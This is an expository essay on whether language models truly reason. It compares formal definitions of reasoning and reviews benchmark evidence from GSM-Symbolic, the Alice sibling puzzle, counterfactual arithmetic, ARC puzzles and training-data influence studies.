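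In the same appendix, Lawrence and Maasch consider a program that answers "4" to every question. They concede that it trivially meets the standard of exact rule application, but object that it is useless for arithmetic because its answers are usually wrong. That objection does not apply to the table program for addition, whose rule is to find the entry for the two numbers and print it. Every entry is true, so the program's steps are sound as well as valid. Block's conversation machine, philosophers' standard example of intelligent behavior without intelligence, also meets the definition because it applies one search rule exactly.

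The checklist partly addresses this problem. Researchers using it check whether a system carries out a "useful, nontrivial reasoning process beyond standard ML inference", where "ML inference" means running a trained model. The table would presumably fail this check. But the checklist doesn't explain what makes a process nontrivial, and it is advice to researchers rather than part of the definitions, which deliberately include trivial cases.

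One could instead require general rules. The museum system's rule works for any X and Y, while each entry in the addition table works for one pair of numbers. That would restore the intended contrast, but how general must a rule be? Each range rule in the partial-rules program covers a hundred pairs of numbers, which is more than one and much less than all of them. (Some people make the more radical claim that, with enough freedom in how we match them up, any network can be said to run any algorithm.)

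Philosophers often require more than generality. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, describes a tradition in which a reasoner draws a conclusion because of how it construes the evidence. The table program would fail this test because it doesn't construe evidence at all. But the speaker warns that this tradition may make inference too intellectual. It is also unclear how an engineer would test whether a system construes evidence.

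A better response to the problem is to accept that validity is relative to a set of rules. A language model can exactly apply the rule "multiply these numbers by these weights" while conforming to modus ponens only most of the time. It is then a valid reasoner with respect to its own arithmetic, but perhaps a zombie with respect to logic. Under this definition, we can't say whether a model reasons until we specify the rules.

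### Are scale and performance enough?

Lawrence and Maasch reply to two objections that a definition like theirs is impractical or unnecessary. The first is that hand-written rules have already failed, and that larger models with more data and computing power will be enough. This objection draws on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Lawrence and Maasch answer that a system can learn the rules, so people don't have to write them by hand. They also deny that rule-based AI has failed, citing Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and AlphaProof, which solves Olympiad problems by combining a neural network with formal proof.

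They call it speculation that scaling is sufficient, and cite a survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey is weak evidence because it records opinions in a field that changes quickly. The reply about learning is stronger, and it also shows that the two sides don't really conflict, since both are right if a big enough network learns to apply general rules exactly.

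The second objection is that how a system works hardly matters if it consistently scores high. Lawrence and Maasch agree that zombies are good enough for some uses. But any test covers a finite number of cases, and they think people need a guarantee about the process when dealing with rare events, deliberate attacks, or high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine and policing.

This is reasonable, but they also argue that any field that needs correct answers needs valid processes, because soundness requires validity. That follows only if "correct" means "sound" in their sense. A correct answer can come from an invalid process, and sometimes we can verify the answer itself. If Lean accepts a proof, its checker guarantees that the proof is correct, however the model found it. Validity also doesn't guarantee good performance, as the program that always answers "4" shows.

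### The model as a Markov kernel

Højer, who found the existing definitions unclear, also thinks that language models fail to meet them. He begins by describing a language model as a Markov kernel, a map from each possible input to a probability distribution over outputs. The input is the context x, meaning the tokens the model can currently see, and the kernel κ gives a distribution over the next token. The probability that token y follows context x is written κ(y | x).

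The vocabulary and the context length are limited, so the number of possible contexts is finite, and one could in principle write the kernel as a table with a row for each context. Like Block's list of conversations, the table would be far too big to store, so a real model contains the kernel only implicitly, in its weights.

Højer points out that training adjusts the weights to make the observed text likely, and that nothing in this process forces the kernel to conform to logic. A model trained on mostly logical text will often produce logical text, but he attributes this to regularities in the data. He cites experiments in which models gave inconsistent answers when researchers reworded a problem without changing its logic. He therefore recommends that researchers replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample. This may not help much,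 since philosophers also use "inference" for the demanding kind of thinking he wants to keep separate.

### Measuring how closely a model follows logic

Højer proposes two measures of how logical a kernel is. The first, ε (epsilon), concerns changes to the context that preserve its logic, such as putting the premises in a different order. The model's predictions should hardly change:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | reworded x) ≤ ε

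The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when no outcome has a nonzero probability in both.

The second measure, δ (delta), concerns a rule of inference such as modus ponens. Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should give y a high probability, and should do so however the premises are worded:

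κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfectly logical kernel would have ε = 0 and δ = 0. To see how the measures work, suppose that a model has only three words to choose from, and gives them these invented probabilities:

| Context | closed | open | busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| If today is Monday, the museum is closed. Today is Monday. So the museum is … | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Today is Monday. If today is Monday, the museum is closed. So the museum is … | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
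| Today is Monday. The museum is closed if today is Monday. So the museum is … | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The distance between the first two rows is ½ × (0.06 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.06. The distance between the first and third is ½ × (0.34 + 0.31 + 0.03) = 0.34, the largest between any two rows. Since the limit must hold for every rewording, ε is at least 0.34. The lowest probability for "closed" is 0.60, so δ is at least 0.40. A single awkward wording can therefore make a model that handles most wordings well look much less logical.

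We need both ε and δ. A model that always answered "closed" would have a perfect ε of 0 because it ignores its input. We would detect this fault only by measuring δ on problems with different answers.

By these measures, Højer is closer to Lawrence and Maasch than their verdicts suggest. In all three rows "closed" is the most likely word, so a program that always prints the most likely word would answer correctly every time. More generally, if δ is below 0.5, the conclusion that follows from the rule always has more than half of the probability, so such a program follows the rule exactly even though its probabilities do so only approximately. If the program instead samples words according to their probabilities, the risk of an error grows with the number of steps. With a 94% chance of getting each step right, and no chance to correct mistakes, it would get through twenty steps without error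 only 29% of the time.

### Does the description rule out reasoning?

A language model is a Markov kernel, but that doesn't show that it can't reason. A kernel specifies the probability of each output given each input, but not how the model computes them. The three adding programs, for example, have the same kernel because they give the same answer to every sum, but they compute that answer in different ways. If the column program reasons, then a system can be a Markov kernel and still reason.

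A Markov process is called memoryless because its next output depends only on its present state, not on how it reached that state. In a language model, the present state includes everything the model has written that still fits in its context. Being memoryless need not be a serious limitation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is memoryless in the same sense, because its next move depends only on its current configuration. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that an idealized transformer that writes t tokens before answering can simulate any Turing machine computation of t steps.

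*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how much written memory can matter when models generate an artificial language with a hierarchical structure. Models that could see only a limited stretch of text produced sequences that were measurably less coherent than the real language. The paper proves that a next-token model can reproduce the language exactly with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. In experiments, transformers that wrote reasoning traces also matched the language. These results show that next-token prediction is compatible with exact outputs, but not that the transformers followed the language's rules internally.

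Højer acknowledges that transformers are much more complicated than textbook Markov models, and asks whether this should change how we describe them. His answer is that, however expressive the model is, training has optimized it to find the most likely next token. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to this kind of argument in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They joke that evolution has made humans "just next-child producers", and point out that this simple objective still produced complicated minds. They also note that most current models are trained further with other objectives, using rewards from human feedback or fixed rules.

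Hussain and colleagues mainly criticize people who dismiss language models without saying what the models lack. Højer does say what he thinks is missing, a guarantee of logical consistency, but people don't have one either. Hussain and colleagues also ask critics to apply the same standards to humans, who are prone to many fallacies. If reasoning required ε and δ to be exactly zero, hardly anyone would count as ever having reasoned.

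### Opposite verdicts on the same kind of model

The word-pair model that Lawrence and Maasch count as reasoning is a Markov model, the kind of system Højer uses to explain why language models do not reason. They agree about how such a model works but use different criteria for reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch ask whether it applies its own probability rules exactly, while Højer asks whether its outputs are guaranteed to follow the rules of logic.

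The two approaches partly complement each other. Lawrence and Maasch demand exactness but let almost anything be a rule. Højer names the rules that matter and proposes measures of departure from them, but he admits that these would show only how stable a kernel is. Both measures depend only on inputs and outputs, so a lookup table could score zero on them. To use the algorithmic criterion, researchers have to choose a general rule in advance, such as modus ponens or carrying in addition. They can use δ to measure how reliably a model's answers conform to that rule, but they need other evidence to show whether the model gets those answers by applying it.

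## Tests that reword a problem but keep its logic

A model may get a problem right because it works out the answer or because it has seen the problem before. Researchers can look for the difference by changing the names, numbers or sentence order, or by adding an irrelevant detail. The new version requires the same inference as the old one, so if accuracy falls, features that shouldn't matter were probably helping to produce the original answers.

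These tests make the behavioral criterion stricter but still don't require looking inside the model. A model that has memorized a set of problems with their answers will do well on the originals and badly on the reworded versions. Højer's ε expresses this idea mathematically, as a limit on how far a model's predictions may shift when the wording changes. The tests in this section measure that shift more crudely, by counting right answers.

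### Grade-school math with new names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024). It is based on GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems that require only basic arithmetic. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so its problems could easily have ended up in models' training data. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring divisions to come out even. Then they generated 50 problems from each template, which gave them 50 tests of 100 problems each.

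In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The total is 190. If he picks *a* kiwis on Friday and *b* on Saturday, the total is 3*a* + *b*.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples and telling them to think step by step. They also made two further kinds of test. One added conditions that a solver had to take into account, such as a discount on large bills. The other added a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference. In Oliver's case, five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Here are the results for five of the models, in percent correct:

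| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

New names and numbers lowered the small models' accuracy by several points and barely changed GPT-4o's. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. Adding the irrelevant clause caused much larger drops, even for o1-mini and o1-preview, which were among the first reasoning models. On the kiwi problem, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

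Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that these models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. They define logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to reach a new goal, so they use behavioral evidence to argue that models fail the algorithmic criterion.

The four columns do not support this conclusion equally well. Problems with added conditions require more inference, so a lower score on them doesn't show that surface features drove the answers. But arithmetic errors are not the main cause of the models' failures on these problems. In Gemma's written solutions, 97% of the calculations were right. At that rate, it would get ten calculations in a row right about three quarters of the time, yet it solved only 42% of the problems.

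Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that several of the results, including small drops in the second column, could be due to chance. If Gemma had a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on tests of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, more than the 3 points observed. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant on these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, instead of having a 79% chance of solving a problem, someone who understands it should solve every version that differs only in its names, which Gemma did not do. The dispute doesn't affect the results with irrelevant clauses, because chance can't explain a fall from 85% to 18%.

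### Alice's brother

In their paper *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested models on a much shorter question: if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too.

They wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each to the models many times. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. These versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so we can't tell whether the numbers or the order caused the errors, though neither should matter.

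Nezhurina and colleagues looked for simpler explanations by asking three control questions: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question. The models coped with the controls, so they could evidently add small numbers, follow simple family relations and count Alice as a girl. They had difficulty combining these abilities to see that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

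Taking the most common answer from many tries would not have helped, because on the hard versions that answer was wrong. But Nezhurina and colleagues don't conclude that the models can't reason at all. When the large models got the right answer, the steps they wrote were usually correct too. Reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (released in January 2025), also did much better on some versions of such puzzles than on others.

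### Which changes cause trouble

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys similar weaknesses across many other tasks. It treats lack of robustness as its own type of failure, in which a model seems to do well but its performance is unstable. Models can change their answers when researchers reorder a problem's premises or its multiple-choice options. They are also sensitive to a question's framing and length, whether it is in the first or third person, and whether it includes distracting information. Researchers have tested for the same weakness in programming tasks by renaming functions and variables. GPT-4o and o1-mini could pass many standard tests of whether they can work out what other people believe, but small changes to the story still caused errors.

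The survey suggests several causes. Training text contains human biases, and human raters may reward answers that reflect their own. In most language models, each position can use only the tokens before it, which may make the order of information matter more than it should.

One common remedy is to train models on reworded problems. Song and colleagues find that this works but is expensive and hard to extend to new domains. Such training also makes the tests less informative, because a model that has practiced on thousands of problems with changed names may have learned to handle changed names and little else.

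### Very easy questions for the models of 2026

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about the models of 2026, points out that people still often cite GSM-Symbolic. The models in the original study are now more than two years old. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

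*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam whose questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer a whole family correctly across repeated attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this measure, 92%.

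These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries.

The lower score for whole families doesn't by itself show that the variations caused the errors. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. To tell random errors from sensitivity to wording, we have to compare repeated answers to one version with answers to other versions. Nezhurina and colleagues did this, and GPT-4's errors were not random, since it nearly always failed one version and nearly always solved another.

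Many of the errors on the exam may have little to do with reasoning, since a model that counts five mugs where there are four may still reason correctly from that count. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

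### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they actually say, sometimes while tired, distracted or lost in a long sentence. The same distinction applies to reasoning, as when someone who knows how to add gets a bill wrong late at night.

Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail easy questions because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The five best models got a perfect score when one correct answer in repeated attempts was enough, which suggests that they have the ability. This measure is generous, since someone guessing on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time, but guessing wouldn't explain a model being right 97% of the time on its first try.

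Irrelevant clauses may cause errors because models misread what the questioner wants. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, and people usually mention things in conversation for a reason. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, a loaf of sourdough costs $9 and a muffin costs $3. The question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39. A person could easily read the question that way too, though subtracting five kiwis because they are small is harder to excuse.

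If we excuse every wrong answer as a slip, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. A better approach is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether accuracy recovers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this by giving models eight worked examples that contained irrelevant clauses, with solutions that did not use them. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so misreading the task probably doesn't fully explain these two small models' errors. Researchers could run a similar check on visual questions by replacing each picture with an accurate description in words.

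### Passing without a general method

A program could pass these tests without any general method of solving problems. It could pass GSM-Symbolic with only 100 formulas, such as 3*a* + *b* for Oliver's kiwis, and a way to recognize which template a problem came from. It would solve all 5,000 versions but fail on a new kind of problem. The question about Alice is easier still, because Nezhurina and colleagues used numbers no larger than seven, so a lookup table with 49 entries would cover every case.

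Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give a subtler example. Suppose a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, has to continue this text: "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". It could reach the valid conclusion, "Sam made dinner", by finding the name that has appeared only once, Sam, and copying it along with the words that followed it. This trick works for any pair of names and activities, so a model that used it would pass every test that changed only those.

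If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same trick produces "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each form. Most models usually gave the trick's answer to both forms, whether or not it was valid. The experiment measured only outputs, so it does not prove that the models used this trick. But it shows that a good test also needs some changes that alter the right answer.

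Chan and colleagues also argue that we shouldn't treat a base model's invalid conclusions as reasoning errors. A textbook may give a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting text well. They recommend that researchers focus on models trained to follow instructions, because those models' answers are more plausibly attempts to be correct. The distinction between competence and performance applies here too, since a base model may have an ability that a test fails to elicit. Mirzadeh and colleagues included some base models, but the objection does not affect their results for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview.

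### How much consistency to demand

Mirzadeh and colleagues set a very strict standard. They expect a true reasoner to solve either every version of a problem or none when only the names change. They acknowledge that people sometimes slip, but believe this is very rare in grade-school arithmetic.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, reports that people's answers to reworded questions about values matched about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models were consistent 100% of the time. Because the benchmark is for models that stand in for people in surveys, it counts the models' greater consistency as a flaw. When researchers reversed the answer options in a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing one of the answers fell by about 4 percentage points. These questions have no correct answer, so people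 may well be more consistent in arithmetic, but the results are a reason to measure human consistency instead of assuming it.

Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent, so a fairer test would be whether a change in wording affects a model more than it affects people who understand the problem and have time to check their work. GPT-4 clearly failed this test on the question about Alice, because a careful adult who can solve it for one brother and four sisters can also solve it for four brothers and one sister. An average of 86% on Humanity's First Exam is harder to judge. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can do, but a person answering hundreds of questions about pictures, several times each, would make mistakes too. A fair comparison would score people by the same rule, under which one wrong answer fails a whole family of questions.

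## Does reasoning require problems unlike the training data?

A program with 100 stored formulas could pass GSM-Symbolic, because changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. Some people therefore say that a model reasons only if it can solve problems unlike those in its training data. This criterion is hard to apply, because a problem can differ from the training data in several ways and outsiders rarely know what the data contain.

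### Four kinds of novelty

A problem may be a new instance of a familiar type. The sum 58,213 + 90,467 has probably never appeared in print, but anyone who knows the school method can do it.

A problem may also combine familiar steps in a new way. An example is the question "How many letters are in the name of the capital of the country that won the first football World Cup?" To answer it, one has to recall that Uruguay won and that its capital is Montevideo, then count ten letters. Perhaps nobody has put these three steps together before.

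Much of a problem can be familiar even when its rules are new. Addition in base 9, for example, carries at nine instead of ten, but the method of adding columns and carrying is the same as in base 10. Some answers are also the same, such as 12 + 13 = 25, because no column reaches nine.

Finally, a solution may use a new method. A child asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 may notice that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, and so get 5,050. The problem and its answer are old, and adding the numbers one at a time would also have worked, but the child has found a new method.

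The pairing trick is new to the child, but mathematicians have known it for centuries. Novelty is relative to experience, and for a language model the relevant experience is its training data. If nobody knew an answer before a model produced it, the model can't have copied it. But such an answer may not need a new method. For example, almost certainly nobody has seen the product of two random 50-digit numbers, but schools teach the method for calculating it.

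### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 familiar kinds of task with the usual conditions changed, which they called counterfactual tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 = 100. The 7 and 2 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, and then the 2, the 6 and the carried 1 make nine again.

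The researchers also asked the models which number comes after a given one, to check that they understood the instruction. The results below show the percentage GPT-4 got right. For the sums, the researchers told it to think step by step.

| Base | Next number | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 60 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90 | 39 | 88 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91 | 57 | 87 |
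| 16 | 100 | 74 | 89 |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in writing. Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 could usually tell whether a four-move chess opening was legal (88% correct), but it scored 54%, hardly better than guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting places.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied at least partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They don't claim that the models only recite, and they say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. Models that did well on a familiar task also tended to do well on its unfamiliar version. They also note that base 9 isn't a novel concept, so the test concerns unusual rules more than entirely new ones.

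These results don't show that GPT-4 lacked a general procedure for ordinary addition. The column program satisfies most versions of the algorithmic criterion, yet it would get 27 + 62 wrong in base 9, printing 89, because it carries only when a column goes past nine. A procedure that fails in base 9 is narrow, but it can still work perfectly well in base 10. The last column of the table also suggests that much of GPT-4's difficulty was in getting started, since a few examples more than doubled its score in base 9. The models in this study are more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

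### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to find out which training documents an answer depends on. The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an estimate instead:

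influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here L is the model's error on the document, and f is the log-probability the model gives to a particular answer. The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as each weight changes. Learning from the document pushes the weights in the direction −∇L. The matrix H⁻¹ adjusts this push for the curvature of the overall training error, and ∇f converts the adjusted push into a change in the answer's log-probability. A document with positive influence made the answer more likely.

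The researchers studied two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion, and 5 million documents from the models' training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple math questions, such as what (7 − 4) × 7 equals or how to find the slope of the line between two points.

For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the math questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain the low math figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that gave the answers to individual steps but did not rank in the top 500.

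Documents that showed how to do the calculation did rank highly. For each of the larger model's 20 slope questions, the top 100 documents included formulas or computer code for finding a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers. Answers to factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents.

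So the models seem to have learned the method from their training data and applied it to new instances. A student who learns to calculate slopes from a textbook doesn't invent the method either, so using a learned method can arguably still count as reasoning.

The sample of 5 million documents was small, so it could have missed the most influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. They also ignored the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and chose only types of problem that the models solved correctly at least 80% of the time. The study is good evidence against recall of answers in easy math, but provides little evidence about harder problems.

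Later work supports the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained first on abstract, structured data later learned more from ordinary language, code and mathematics, but it did not trace particular answers to their sources.

### The ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid.

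Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills from limited experience. On a test of skill alone, a system could make up for low intelligence with extensive practice. His puzzles therefore give only a few examples and assume only basic notions, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry, that he considered close to innate in people. He also kept some of the puzzles private. The rule behind a puzzle may be new, but it usually combines familiar operations such as moving or recoloring, so most puzzles require a new combination of steps rather than a new method.

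Models have improved quickly on these tests. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on the original set in 2024. Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on it. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test was released in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

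By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. These figures and Astra's ARC-AGI-2 score come from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Anyone quoting an ARC-AGI-3 score should therefore name the setup, which changed Astra's score by almost 30 points.

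### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can solve an ARC puzzle without finding the rule its designer intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues looked for such cases in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked the models to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, and then classified the rules by hand.

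In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the color in the middle of a row. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with each number representing a color. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it ignored the colors' positions.

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because o3 saw tables of numbers while people saw pictures, and people might have used number patterns too if they had seen tables. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. And a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, although the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

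Claude's answer to the middle-color puzzle used a shortcut, skipping the inference the puzzle was meant to require. But finding the rarest numbers and putting them in order is a rule that someone can apply step by step to any grid, so it may well satisfy the algorithmic criterion. Calling it a failure to reason because people would have used a different concept comes close to what Block called chauvinism. The study better supports its narrower conclusion, that a high score does not show that a model has grasped the humanlike concepts the puzzles are supposed to test.

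Someone who has grasped a rule should be able to do more with it than solve one puzzle. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could use the rules of 400 public ARC puzzles in five other ways. A model had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backward from an output grid to a possible input. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the original puzzles, but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%.

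Part of this drop is unsurprising, since failing a single test meant failing the puzzle. The drop was much larger on 50 new puzzles, where the models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of the puzzles. Most of the models had little time to reason, so they could probably do better with more.

### Secret training data

Those 50 puzzles were new because the researchers made them by hand. It is hard to know whether a model was trained on a public puzzle. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it for contamination, meaning test problems or close copies of them. *PotARCin* cites reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on public ARC puzzles.

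Researchers can look for indirect signs that a model relies on its training data. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC grids with symbols such as "&" and "@", which left the rules unchanged. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original test and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual numbers. That explanation is reasonable, but rows of punctuation might also be harder for a model to process for other reasons.

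Another sign of contamination is a lower score on new problems. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC. Eight models with public weights averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the originals, which had been online since 2023. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new puzzles could also be harder. For example, the new counting puzzles show the count as colored stripes drawn over the grid, which may be harder to interpret than the separate bars in the originals.

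Each new puzzle had ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%, so it often found only part of the rule or applied it unreliably. A much smaller network that Mondorf and colleagues trained only on these puzzles got 18% of the grids right after seeing three examples of each rule, and 77% after seeing 24. It could learn most of the rules, but it needed more examples than the handful Chollet thought should be enough.

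They also found that Qwen's activations tended to be more alike for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recoloring, even when the puzzles looked different. This could become evidence for the mechanistic criterion, but they haven't yet changed the activations to see whether the answers change.

Access to the training data would help, but it wouldn't settle whether a problem is new. Searches for matching text miss reworded copies and answers in other languages, and Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English factual questions in Spanish or Portuguese documents. Their method doesn't depend on matching words, but using it to rank all the training data for one question would take about as much computation as the original training. Researchers also haven't agreed on how different a problem must be from those in the training data to count as new.

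Counting the possible problems can sometimes show that a model has solved new ones, without a search of its training data. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The game has far too many possible positions to memorize, yet the model usually produced legal moves. Probes could also read the contents of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model must have handled many new positions correctly, but they all came from the same game, so the argument does not extend to new rules or methods.

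### Two disproved conjectures

Mathematical research offers stronger evidence of novelty, because a model can't have memorized a result that nobody knew. Two discoveries from 2026 are especially useful examples.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

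According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a general-purpose reasoning model solved the problem in one shot. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested that it had relied on its own chain of thought, without using the proof checker Lean. OpenAI has not released the original chain of thought, only a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders can check the proof, but they have only this edited account of how the model found it.

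The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to move every point of a space to a new position. The conjecture was that if such a formula can be reversed near each point, so that no two neighboring points end up in the same place, then the whole formula can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes that the mathematician Stephen Smale included it in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the 21st century.

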